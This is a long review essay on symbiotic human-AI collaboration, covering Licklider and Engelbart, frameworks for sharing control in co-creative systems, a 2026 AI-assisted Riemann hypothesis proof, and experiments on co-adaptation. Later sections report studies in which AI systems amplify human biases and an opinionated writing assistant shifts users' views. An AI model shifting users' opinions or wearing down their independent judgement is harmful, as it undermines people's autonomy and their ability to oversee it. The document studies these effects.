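# Symbiotic AI and the blurred line between user and tool

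## What is symbiotic AI, and how does it differ from using a tool?

Symbiotic AI is artificial intelligence designed for close, continuing collaboration with a person, in which the person and the system adapt to and influence each other. This mutual change is called co-adaptation, and most software does not work this way. A spell-checker, for example, underlines words that are not in its list. Apart from a few names the writer adds, it does the same thing on the thousandth day as on the first, and she can check its results in a dictionary. A symbiotic writing assistant might run on a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it) and keep a record of one writer's drafts and corrections. After a year, it proposes openings in her style and no longer offers the kinds of phrase she used to reject. She has learned what it is likely to propose, and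 begins her paragraphs in whatever way gets the best continuation from it. If someone then asks her whether a particular sentence reflects her own taste, she may have trouble answering, because her taste and the assistant's output have each changed in response to the other.

### Licklider's partner and Engelbart's clerk

J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who had moved into computing, named the idea in March 1960 in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. He complained that the computers of the day could only solve problems that somebody had already stated in full. He imagined a commander trying to direct a battle with such a computer. The commander formulates his problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and gets a 20-foot sheet of paper next week, after the battle is over. Licklider wanted the machine to help earlier, while a person is still working out what the question is.

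Part of his evidence was a record he kept in the spring and summer of 1957 of what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by searching, calculating and plotting graphs. He once spent several hours on calculations to make six experimental results comparable, then needed only a few seconds to see what they showed. He admitted that observing only himself gave him thin evidence, but it explains the division of labour he proposed. Humans would set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, fix the criteria and evaluate the results, while machines would do the "routinizable" work between decisions.

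Licklider distinguished symbiosis from two other arrangements. In older man-machine systems, the operator supplied the initiative, the direction and the criterion, and the machinery was a "mere extension" of the arm or the eye. In large control systems that engineers had meant to be fully automatic, people stayed on mainly to do whatever had proved infeasible to automate. Two remarks in the paper don't quite fit its neat division of labour. Licklider expected the contributions of man and computer to blend so completely in many operations that analysts would struggle to separate them, for instance when both come up with relevant precedents and the computer then suggests what the man was already inclined to do. He also wrote that humans would set the goals "at least in the early years".

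Two years later, the engineer Douglas Engelbart described a rather different aim in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He wanted to increase a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions. In his example, an architect designs a building on a steep hillside with the help of a computer, his "clerk". The architect enters a floor slab and some walls, and the clerk redraws the scene. When he checks for glare, the clerk calculates that one window will reflect the sun onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it. But Engelbart wanted to improve the whole system of the trained human and his artefacts, language and methods, and he held that any added intelligence belongs to that system. This idea is close to what philosophers later called the extended mind.

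*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a review of sixty years of work on human-AI collaboration, presents Licklider and Engelbart as founders of rival traditions, with Licklider treating the machine as a co-equal colleague and Engelbart treating it as a tool. In this account, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman continues Engelbart's tradition when he asks designers to build "supertools" instead of teammates. The contrast is useful but oversimplified. Licklider wanted people to think with a computer as they would with a colleague, but he left the goals and the evaluation to humans and gave the machine "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern recognition. Engelbart's tool is one component of a system that is intelligent as a whole, which is not how people usually describe a tool. Tong also finds that writers often use "augmented" and "symbiotic" intelligence interchangeably,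 so the label alone is a poor guide to what an author means.

### Present definitions

Some definitions cover only what the machine does. In *Towards a Definition of Symbiotic Relations Between Humans and Machines* (2017), Gamberini and Spagnolli count a device as symbiotic if it collects information from its users on its own, interprets that information to build a model of them, makes decisions meant to simplify their task, and learns from the results. The information may be brain signals or traces they leave on the web, and users need not know that the device is collecting it. The definition doesn't require users to adapt, so a recommendation service that learns a customer's habits without telling them would qualify.

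*Building Symbiotic Artificial Intelligence* (Calvano, Curci and colleagues, University of Bari, 2025) treats symbiotic AI as a subtype of human-centred AI, the school of design that involves users in development and aims for safe, reliable and trustworthy systems. The subtype is distinguished by a "continuing and deeper" collaboration that augments both human and AI without hampering the human's autonomy or the AI's performance. The paper also draws four design principles from 58 publications. Its literature search returned 762 results, only one of which came from the query that paired symbiotic AI with the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The principles therefore come mostly from writing about human-centred AI and the Act in general, and the definition reads best as a target for designers. It is awkward for anyone else because it includes benefit and autonomy.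 An assistant that leaves its user less able to work alone does not count as symbiotic, however closely the two are coupled, so the definition rules out harmful symbiotic AI by stipulation.

Carnevale, Lombardi and Lisi, also at Bari, go further in *A Human-Centred Approach to Symbiotic AI* (2024). They describe a relation beyond that of controller and controlled, between two agents "potentially equal in decision-making". The machine may change a decision or step in while the person is making it, and each side keeps some control over the other. Mackay's *Parasitic or Symbiotic?* (2024), a short statement of what interface research should aim for, emphasises "reciprocal co-adaptation", in which users learn from systems and adapt them, while the systems learn from users and affect them. Mackay would let users choose how much to delegate, up to keeping full control, which is much more cautious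 than treating person and machine as potentially equal.

Symbiotic AI seems best defined as a relationship in which a person and an AI influence each other over a long period. Whether both benefit, and how equal they are, seem more like questions to investigate in each case than requirements for calling the relationship symbiotic.

### The biological analogy

Licklider took his model from the fig tree. The insect *Blastophaga* pollinates the tree, and its larva lives and feeds in the ovary of the fig. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, which needs the tree for food. Biologists call this mutualism, but they use "symbiosis" more broadly. The German mycologist Anton de Bary defined it in the late nineteenth century as the persistent living together of unrelated organisms. According to *A new lexicon in the age of microbiome research* (Bosch, Blaser and colleagues, 2024), biologists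 then sorted the cases by their effect on fitness, roughly success in surviving and reproducing. In mutualism both partners gain, in commensalism one gains and the other is unaffected, and in parasitism one gains at the other's expense. Some biologists wanted to reserve "symbiosis" for mutualism, and the dispute lasted more than a century, but according to *Structural plasticity in root-fungal symbioses* general textbooks now use the broad sense.

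In the broad biological sense, a tapeworm is a symbiont. Writers on AI mostly use the narrow sense, in which both partners benefit. Licklider already leaned that way when he quoted a definition that mentions only close association and put the word "cooperative" in front of it. Mackay even uses "parasitic" and "symbiotic" as opposites in a title. The narrow usage turns a description into a recommendation, and it obscures the fact that the same partner can do both good and harm. Bosch and colleagues give the example of *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium that raises the risk of ulcers and of cancer in the lower stomach but lowers the risk of some cancers higher up. Similarly, a writing assistant could conceivably help a writer finish more articles while making it harder for her to begin one unaided.

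In *Smartphones*, an article from the Australian National University, the researcher Brown describes users and their phones as "at least some of the time, akin to hosts and their parasites". Brown adds that a host needs to be able to detect exploitation and respond to it. Phones make both hard because the exploitation is often hidden and people have handed over tasks such as memory and navigation to their phones.

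A deeper objection to the comparison is that nothing seems to be good or bad for a machine. Carnevale and colleagues trace the problem to Aristotle, who held that a living thing moves and grows by itself, while an artefact moves only because someone moves it. Software that learns has weakened that contrast. The biologists Maturana and Varela drew a better one between organisms, whose processes preserve and reproduce the organism itself, and ordinary machines, whose processes produce something other than the machine. Carnevale and colleagues conclude that AI systems lack what Spinoza called *conatus*, the striving to go on existing. A chatbot may improve, but it does not appear to do so for any good of its own. Gamberini and Spagnolli make a similar concession in a footnote, saying that nobody credits symbiotic technology with the needs or rights of its user. This is a serious difficulty because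 all three biological categories require a judgement of how each partner fares, and that judgement may not be possible for a machine.

The evolutionary biologist Rainey (2026) reaches a related conclusion in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* by considering reproduction. Tools and language have changed the course of human evolution, but they still depend on human populations to sustain them. Today's language models accumulate improvements through retraining, but they persist without having offspring. A writer and her AI assistant do not form a new individual in the evolutionary sense. To do so, a human and an AI system would have to reproduce as a pair and pass on the pair's organisation, so that natural selection could act on the combination.

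*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) defends the symbiosis analogy on the grounds that the dependence is mutual. AI systems rely on humans for data, energy, maintenance, evaluation and legal permission, just as humans rely on them for memory, search and prediction. This is true, but it doesn't show that AI systems benefit from the relationship, since a car also relies on people for fuel and repairs without benefiting from them.

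*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) gives a better answer by judging whether each side is better off by its payoff, roughly how far it gets what it prefers, rather than by its fitness. Mohseni infers an AI population's preferences from what the systems reliably do, makes no claim about their inner states, and calls the relationship mutualistic if humans and AI each do better than they would without the other. This makes the term usable again, though for whole populations and not for one writer and one assistant. It also makes the term less reassuring, because an exchange that benefits both sides can stop doing so. For example, humans might need half of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI, and the AI might not care about them. In that case, once the AI can produce more than half of its full output without human help, no division of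 resources leaves both sides better off than they would be alone.

### Is symbiosis a fact about the machine?

Calling the partnership symbiotic usually implies that both partners are intelligent, and Carnevale and colleagues show how much then depends on the width of that word. They set out three patterns:

- If intelligence is a capacity for organisation, of the sort that mushrooms and worms have, then people already live in symbiosis with their phones and chatbots.
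- If it takes at least the brain activity of a vertebrate, then present systems may not qualify. The philosopher Luciano Floridi rates generative AI below a sheepdog. Symbiosis would require a robot with an animal's intelligence, and the model would be a separate companion, with implants and wearable devices probably left out.
- If only humans are intelligent in the proper sense, because intelligence takes intentionality, self-consciousness and emotion, then symbiosis belongs to speculation about artificial general intelligence.

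This suggests that the choice of definition decides whether a product counts as symbiotic before anyone has examined it. In response, Carnevale and colleagues stop looking for the basis of symbiosis in the machine. They write that symbiosis as such "does not exist", and that people and machines construct it through their interactions, along with the choices and responsibilities that surround a system in use. They treat it as what the sociologist Max Weber called an ideal type, a simplified concept that helps make sense of untidy cases, and are developing a method for assessing systems on that basis.

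This seems right, at least for the practical purpose of deciding what kind of relationship someone has with an assistant. The same assistant could be a symbiotic partner for a writer who has worked with it every day for a year and a plain tool for a colleague who opens it twice a month. But if no list of technical features can settle whether a system is symbiotic, people need another way to tell when use has become partnership.

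### Three marks of a tool

One way to distinguish symbiotic AI from a tool is to examine what people assume when they call something a tool. Licklider's account of older machines contains two of these assumptions, that the user sets the goal and that the user has an independent standard for judging the result. People also ordinarily assume that a tool does not change its user. A spell-checker roughly fits all three assumptions. Symbiotic AI puts each of them in doubt, though to different degrees.

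*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) counters hopeful accounts of symbiosis with the political theorist Langdon Winner's idea of "reverse adaptation", which he defined as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". For example, the writer might drift towards the kinds of article her assistant handles well. She would still make the decisions, and could truthfully say that every piece was her own idea. Reverse adaptation is a concept, not a measurement, and people also adjust their plans to ordinary tools, as when a cook with one pan plans one-pan dinners. But a pan doesn't suggest what to cook, whereas the systems Gamberini and Spagnolli describe infer what the user wants and act on that inference in the background. Gamberini and Spagnolli concede that such systems can infer wrongly. If the user then settles for the result, the system's guess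 replaces her original goal.

Tools have probably always changed their users. Engelbart tied a pencil to a brick, found that he wrote more slowly and less precisely with it, and asked how civilisation would have developed if people had never had a handier writing instrument. He hypothesised that the way people manipulate symbols outside their heads directly affects both their language and their ability to think effectively. His experiment showed only that an awkward instrument makes writing harder, but anyone who has learned to think on paper will grant that a pencil changes its user. Unlike a pencil, an AI writing assistant also changes in response to its user. The writer's habits alter its suggestions, which then alter her habits, so earlier tools are a poor guide to where the process ends up.

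Independent judgement is the most important of the three, because a writer who still has it can notice that her aims or her style have shifted. Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025), in *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, describe how she might lose it. A person can get an answer from her own surroundings, which takes effort, or from a chatbot, which is easier but less reliable. Each time she uses the chatbot, it gathers more information about her and how she sees the world, and its guesses become more plausible to her. Meanwhile she gets less practice at finding things out directly. Doing so is her only way to test the chatbot's answers, but it becomes harder each time, so she does it less and eventually stops. Hu-Bolz and Stovold call this stage characteristic of parasitism, since the machine gains information while the human loses an ability.

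The cycle is a scenario they set out to model, and no people took part in the study. In the simulation, a learning algorithm stands in for the user, and the user's knowledge, the quality of the machine and the complexity of the surroundings each take one of two values. So the work describes how independent judgement could fail but gives no evidence of how often it does. It does sharpen Brown's point about detection, though, because a person in the last stage of the cycle would have little reason to suspect that anything was wrong.

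Other people besides the writer have a stake in whether she can still judge. The user works with the system directly. Under the AI Act, the provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. The deployer is whoever uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. An overseer is assigned to monitor a running system and intervene to reduce its risks. If a newspaper buys the writing assistant for its staff, the company that sells it under its own brand is the provider, the newspaper is the deployer and the writer is the user. The newspaper could appoint an editor as overseer. It could also save money by asking the writer to monitor the assistant herself, but she has spent a year adapting to it.

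## How do co-creative systems share the work between person and machine?

A co-creative system contributes its own ideas or material to something it makes with a person. Suppose the newspaper writer works with her assistant on a short story about a lighthouse keeper. She types a premise and asks how the story might open, and the assistant returns three options. She picks one, cuts its last sentence, renames the keeper and asks for the next scene. An hour later, she decides the story is done.

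Co-creative work involves several jobs: setting the aim, proposing material, selecting from it, editing it and deciding when to stop. Designers can give most of these to either the person or the machine. *A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity* (Singh, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that divide them in different ways. In Lode Encoder, a tool for designing game levels, the AI proposes complete levels and the user paints pieces of them into her own. She has no ordinary editing tools, so she can only recombine what the AI has offered. In one drawing program, the person and the AI both add lines, and neither can erase any. A sketching robot called Cobbie draws only when the user hands it the pen, and only in the area she chooses. A co-writing system might propose five directions for the plot and leave all the selecting to the writer, who can choose only among those five.

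In the lighthouse session, the writer starts every exchange. Under mixed initiative, either the person or the system may take the next step unasked. The assistant might notice that the writer has spent ten minutes on one paragraph, point out that the keeper has no reason to stay on the island, and suggest one. The assistant is then proposing ideas and, to a small extent, setting the aim. NOISA, a musical system, works roughly this way. It monitors how engaged a performer is and adds a melody when engagement drops, so the software determines whether and when to step in.

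Zhang, Wang and Yi (2025), in *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation*, reviewed 134 papers on human-computer interaction and found that researchers often confuse agency with control. Zhang and colleagues define agency as intentionally starting an action and directing it towards a goal, and control as the means of carrying it out. A writer exercises agency when she decides that her story should end sadly, and uses a control when she moves a slider to make the tone darker. The distinction is useful because a writer with a dozen sliders can still have little agency if she just follows the assistant's suggestions for the story. Zhang and colleagues sort controls by their place in a cycle of input, action, output and feedback.

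### Autonomy, initiative and authority

Issak, Rezwana and Harteveld (2025), in *MOSAAIC*, use "control" more broadly, for the whole power to determine, initiate and direct the creative process. From a review of 172 papers they derive three dimensions of it:

- Autonomy is the ability to choose one's own creative actions. The assistant has some if it can introduce a body on the rocks that the writer never mentioned.
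- Initiative is the ability to contribute without waiting for a request.
- Authority is the power to make decisions and direct the process, which includes deciding whether the body stays in the story.

Each dimension runs from full human control to full AI control, with shared control in between. Issak and colleagues separate them because the person can control one while the AI controls another. An improvisational drawing program might keep suggesting ideas while the person is free to accept, change or ignore them, which combines full AI initiative with full human autonomy. A storytelling program might wait for a theme and then write a story that nobody can adjust, which combines full human initiative with full AI autonomy. A single scale of automation would put both programs somewhere in the middle, even though they are nearly opposites.

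Two of the researchers then coded six existing systems. They coded ChatGPT, used as a writing tool, as sharing autonomy with the user, because it interprets prompts in its own way. They coded initiative and authority as fully human, because ChatGPT waits for a prompt and the user decides what to keep. Snake Story, in which a player and an AI take turns writing a story, has the same coding except that initiative is shared. Only LuminAI, a virtual dance partner, and Shimon, a robot that plays the marimba, share all three dimensions with their users. Both improvise, so there is no finished product for anyone to have final authority over.

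These codes come from published descriptions of six systems, most of which the researchers already knew. They record what a design allows, not what happens in a session. The lighthouse writer has full authority over her assistant's text even when she is tired and keeps all of it. The coding of Snake Story also shows how hard it can be to separate autonomy from authority. Issak and colleagues describe its AI as steering the story in unexpected directions, then write that the human "fully dictates" the story's progression. Both can be true if the player can reject every twist, though any twist she accepts still directs the story.

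Someone also has to decide how to distribute control. Issak and colleagues distinguish human-controlled configuration, in which the user sets the system's role, perhaps with a slider for each dimension, from AI-controlled adaptation, in which the system adjusts its own role to the task or to the user's workload and expertise. Four of the six systems combine the two. Adaptation seems convenient, but it lets the system help determine how much control it has. They concede that how to find the right distribution for a given task is still an open question.

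### From support to symbiosis

*Extended Creativity* (Gaggioli, Bartolotta and colleagues, 2025) instead grades whole relationships on two scales. The first is technical autonomy, which has five levels, from transparent programs with fully predictable output to open systems that keep updating their models and might revise their own goals. The second is the agency that people perceive in a system. At the lowest grade the system merely has effects, in the middle it responds to context and chooses among alternatives, and at the top it seems to act with a purpose.

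The scales yield three modes. In *support*, the AI is a tool, like an image editor that corrects brightness and contrast while a graphic designer makes every aesthetic decision. In *synergy*, the person and the AI both contribute and respond to each other. Gaggioli and colleagues describe a fictional novelist who prompts a language model and gets continuations he would not have thought of. He interprets, selects and reshapes them, and the model refines its suggestions in response to his edits. In *symbiosis*, the person and the AI integrate so closely that they form one creative entity. In the example, a hypothetical composer uses a brain-computer interface that turns the motifs she imagines into music and presents new ones that change her brain activity.

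Gaggioli and colleagues call this last mode "still largely theoretical". Their closest existing example is a dress that converts its wearer's brain activity into movement and light, but they describe only the wearer influencing the dress. Their symbiosis requires far more than a long relationship of mutual influence, which Leo and his language model could have without electrodes.

Both frameworks can be applied to the lighthouse story, with the following results for five ways of writing it.

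| Arrangement | Autonomy | Initiative | Authority | Mode in Extended Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant corrects spelling on request | Writer | Writer | Writer | Support |
| The writer asks for openings, picks one and rewrites it | Shared | Writer | Writer | Synergy |
| The assistant also suggests plot twists unasked, and the writer can refuse them | Shared | Shared | Writer | Synergy |
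| The two alternate paragraphs, and neither may delete the other's | Shared | Shared | Shared | Synergy |
| The assistant writes the whole story from one line, and the writer cannot change it | Assistant | Writer | Assistant | None fits well |

MOSAAIC distinguishes these three arrangements better than Extended Creativity, which gives them one label although they would feel quite different to the writer. However, MOSAAIC would give the same codes to her first evening with the assistant and to an evening a year later, when it has learned her style. Gaggioli and colleagues account for this change in Extended Creativity. Their scale of autonomy includes how far a system adapts, and they expect a relationship to shift between modes over time. Neither framework counts how often the writer refuses a suggestion, which may be the best sign of whether her authority has any practical effect.

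### What users make of it

The 62 papers that Singh and colleagues reviewed all evaluated a co-creative system. They date from 2015 to 2023 and cover only artistic tasks, so academic writing and software development are missing, and many of the systems are older than today's language models. In 28 of the papers, users had no control over the AI's contribution and could not remove it from the canvas or performance. Another 16 gave users limited control, and 18 let them remove or alter anything.

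Singh and colleagues counted 29 systems as proactive, meaning that they acted without instruction, in anticipation of a future need or opportunity. The other 33 were not proactive, but they also tended to offer limited control or none, so a user who prompts a program may still be unable to change what it produces.

The review mainly concludes that high user control brings greater satisfaction, trust and sense of ownership. Some of the evidence for this is fairly slight. In one study, 8 of 16 participants said they liked that the AI left decisions to them. In another, writers who had the final edit felt more agency and ownership. Some users would have given up part of a tool's expressiveness for more control. Improvisation is an exception, since leaving some decisions to the partner is the point of it. The conclusion is plausible, but it relies on separate studies of systems that differ in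 much more than control. It also concerns how people feel, which doesn't settle who the author is. Someone who edits last may feel that a text is hers even when most of its ideas came from the machine.

In most of the papers, opinion on proactive systems was divided. Writers in one study welcomed unrequested ideas when they saw the system as a "proposer" but found them distracting when they saw it as a "transcriber", especially in argumentative writing, where they already had a view. People dancing with LuminAI disliked being unable to lead for most of the session. However, novices working with a co-creative partner that shared the initiative concentrated on keeping the exchange interesting, which may have stopped them from giving up. Timing is also difficult. One team proposed that a storytelling robot should offer children ideas only after a long silence, but other researchers found that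 elapsed time alone is a poor indicator of whether someone is unsure.

Co-creative systems are least developed in the area Licklider cared about most, helping a person work out what the question is. Of the 62 papers, 49 dealt with generating ideas and only 5 with clarifying the problem. Sometimes this help came by accident, as when users of one image generator had to describe what they wanted in such detail that they thought harder about it.

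### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In one mathematics project, control over the steps visibly shifted during the work. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero, which help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, instead of an ordinary paper.

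Alpöge chose the problem, which he had hoped since his student days to attack, and at first he also chose the approach. In the announcement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he recalls that he had Claude and himself combine two different ideas from a simplified "toy setting", and that he guided the work to the real situation that resembled it. From there, Claude supplied ideas that left him "in awe".

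Alpöge gives one example. An older argument, by the mathematician Stepanov, settles the counterpart of the hypothesis for function fields. It relies on multiplicity, roughly the number of times over that a function vanishes at a point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude considered imitating multiplicity with a chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested using √X lifts for a sum of length X. By this stage Alpöge had set the goal and Claude was working out how to reach it. Alpöge says Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and he admits to having little mastery of the branch of number theory in which the argument ended up.

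So Alpöge could not read and judge each proposal for the proof, as the writer does for her story. People and software outside the pair did the judging instead. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people had compiled the code by the next day. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and several separate checking programs accepted the proof. Experts had vetted that statement. Alpöge could fall behind because the proof had a standard of success that neither he nor Claude could change. A short story has no such standard, so a writer who can no longer tell good openings from bad ones has nothing comparable to rely on.

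People still decided when the work was ready for release, and their decision was controversial. The mathematician Brian Conrad told the *New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof one does not fully understand. *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), a post on a number theory blog, disagrees. Persiflage argues that proofs used to exist only together with their authors' understanding, but that the two are now separate, and that throwing away a correct proof would help nobody. This seems right, though it leaves a complete proof whose explanation has barely begun. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page working guide, written with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but proves none of them outright.

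In MOSAAIC's terms, Alpöge had most of the autonomy at first and Claude had most of it later, but Alpöge kept authority over the aim and the release throughout. Neither had authority over correctness. It is harder for an outsider to tell who took the initiative, because that depends on which steps Claude took without a prompt.

This history comes from Alpöge, whose employer sells Claude, the other participant. Claude also compiled the project's timeline, which, as Mowshowitz notes, runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. Alpöge warned that where Claude was the expert, he was more or less paraphrasing its summary. Licklider predicted that analysts would have trouble separating the human's share of the work from the computer's, and here even one of the contributors has that trouble.

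### When does a pair outperform its better member?

A weak chess player using a strong chess program will play far better than she does alone, but she may well play worse than the program would without her. An AI can therefore help a person even if the pair does no better than the stronger of the two would alone.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The effect sizes are given as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. On average, people and AI together outperformed people alone by 0.64, a fairly large gain, but did 0.23 worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better.

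The type of task made a difference. When the task was to decide something, such as whether a review was fake, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (an effect size of 0.27). When the task was to create something, they did better (0.19), though that gain could be due to chance, since its confidence interval included zero. Gaggioli and colleagues cite the meta-analysis as suggesting that human-AI collaboration is most promising in open-ended, creative work. The results point that way, but the evidence is weak because only about a tenth of the effect sizes came from creative tasks.

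Relative ability had a clearer effect. Adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone when the people were better at the task, but adding people produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on classifying images of birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. In another, on detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 69 per cent. A likely explanation is that people who know the subject can tell which of the AI's answers to trust, while people who don't will sometimes overrule a correct one. Creative work may suffer less from this because a writer doesn't have to accept or reject the AI's whole answer and can, for example, keep its plot but replace its dialogue.

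All these experiments predate current models. As AI improves, more tasks will presumably resemble the hotel reviews, and a person's interventions will do more harm than good unless she learns when to hold back.

In a later review, Issak and colleagues cite robotics research in which mixed initiative led to better overall performance than exclusive machine control. They also cite work on medical imaging which suggests that removing humans from the process can improve accuracy. They report that expert creators often prefer to lead, while novices benefit when the AI is more directive. This fits the finding about relative ability. Singh and colleagues' evidence on control is less useful here because it concerns satisfaction and ownership rather than the quality of the work. If users will give up some of a tool's range to keep control, they may prefer an arrangement that doesn't produce the best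 work.

The mathematical results of 2026 are harder to interpret. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a contrast that the journalist Konstantin Kakaes made in *Quanta Magazine*. OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of which its AI produced from a single prompt, whereas Levent Alpöge worked with Claude for months on the Riemann hypothesis. This suggests that AI needed almost no human help on many problems. But Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have proved the Riemann hypothesis without extensive guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician.

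Marcus may be right, but the qualification Marcus adds, "as far as I can tell", matters because Alpöge's account shows only that the pair did better than he would have done alone. Showing that the pair also did better than Claude alone would take a trial in which the same model, with the same computing power, attempted the problem without him. Persiflage suspects that Alpöge's record reflects both skill in steering AI and access to better models and more computing power, but cannot say how much each contributed. Selection bias is also a problem, because a mathematician who guides an AI for months and gets nowhere is unlikely to announce it.

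The lighthouse writer could run the missing comparison on a small scale. She would write one story alone, have the assistant write another from the same premise, and write a third with it. Readers who do not know which is which would then need to judge the stories, because after a year with the assistant she is no longer a neutral judge.

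## How far do users and AI systems change each other?

The lighthouse writer is a poor judge of her own stories because a year with the assistant may have changed her taste. The assistant's output has also changed over that year. The term "co-adaptation" covers both changes, but they happen in quite different ways. An assistant's developers can describe how it adapts, but finding out how it changes its users requires experiments on people.

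### What changes on the system's side

A language model's output depends on its weights (the numbers set during training) and its input (the text it receives for each reply). A developer can adapt a system to a user by changing the weights, or by having the surrounding software change the input without changing the model.

Within a single chat, only the input changes. The software sends the model the conversation so far along with each new message. If the writer says at the start that she hates adverbs, that comment is still in the input for the tenth reply, but not in a new chat. Stored memory saves notes or transcripts and adds them to the input of later chats. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), for example, people talked to a chatbot once a week for a month, and the researchers put the logs of earlier weeks into its prompt. This lets a chatbot refer to what someone told it three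 weeks ago without any change to the model.

Personalisation can change a model's input or its weights. Software that adds a profile of the user to every prompt changes only the input, but a developer could also train a model for one person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical therapy chatbot whose developer learns what one user, Charlie, approves of and then trains the chatbot to score well by that standard. Because this training changes the weights, Charlie could not undo it by deleting a note from a profile.

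Developers also train models on feedback from many users at once. They commonly collect people's judgements of a model's answers and train a second model, called a preference model, to predict those judgements (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, *Who's in Charge?*, 2026). They then adjust the assistant so that its answers get high scores from the preference model. Developers now often add training material generated from written specifications of how the assistant should behave, but human feedback is still central. This training changes the model itself, for everyone who receives the new version. The writer's own ratings would have almost no effect among so many, and she would get a model shaped by other people's ratings.

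The part of the assistant that has adapted to her in particular is therefore probably a file of notes and old drafts. Someone could delete that file in a moment, but her own habits would take longer to change back.

### Learning a machine's bias

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it classified 65 per cent of new groups as more sad.

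The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When labels carry little usable information, a network can get more of them right by choosing the more common label more often. Glickman and Sharot tested this by training a network on random labels, 53 per cent of which were "more sad", and it classified every group as more sad. A network trained on accurate labels with the same slight majority of "more sad" developed a bias of only 3 percentage points.

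A new set of participants then judged the faces, saw the biased network's answer each time and had a chance to change their own. They answered "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time before working with the network and 56.3 per cent of the time while working with it. The latter figure rose from 50.7 per cent in the first block of trials to 61.4 per cent in the last. These percentages count the answers people gave before they saw the network's answer for the same faces, so they must have learned its bias rather than copied its answers.

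Seeing other people's answers instead did not have this effect, and participants' rate stayed close to its starting level (51.5 per cent against 50.6). One reason is that the people who supplied those answers had not exaggerated the original bias, so participants had less bias to learn. Participants also deferred less to people, changing their answer in 11 per cent of disagreements with a person, compared with 33 per cent of disagreements with the network. To separate the two causes, Glickman and Sharot told some participants that the network was a person and others that human answers came from an AI. Both groups became more biased, though less than participants who knew they were working with the network, which suggests that both the answers and the label matter.

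A second task shows that the same kind of learning can be useful. In it, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots went from left to right. An algorithm that overstated the percentage by about 25 points pushed their estimates up by about 2 points, while an accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but by Glickman and Sharot's measures the two had influenced them equally.

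The effect also appeared with Stable Diffusion, a commercial program that generates images from descriptions. When it made pictures of financial managers, 85 per cent showed white men. After seeing such pictures, people more often chose a white man when asked which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager.

Glickman and Sharot describe these results as a feedback loop, but different people took part in each half of it. One group supplied the answers that trained the network, and another group learned from the network, which stayed fixed. Because no person and network changed each other, the experiments cannot show whether the bias would keep growing or level off.

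The direction of the change also depends on what the system recommends. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 782 people chose character traits to match their first impressions of strangers' faces. They chose alone at first, then with advice they believed came from an AI. Their choices became more stereotyped when the advice followed gender stereotypes, while advice that went against the stereotypes reversed their original bias. The influence of this second kind of advice spread less readily. Participants could see the advice as they chose, so in some cases they may simply have followed it, with no lasting change in how they saw people.

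### Writing with an opinionated assistant

People have much more room to resist an AI's influence when they write a post than when they must choose between two labels. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant configured to argue for one side. Their posts, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards, leaned towards that side.

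To find out how this happens, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) re-examined 1,291 of those sessions in *Reactive Writers*, including 462 in which people wrote without AI. They also interviewed 19 new participants, who watched replays of their own writing sessions and explained what they had been thinking. The assistant ran on GPT-3, a model from 2020, and offered a continuation whenever the writer paused for about two seconds.

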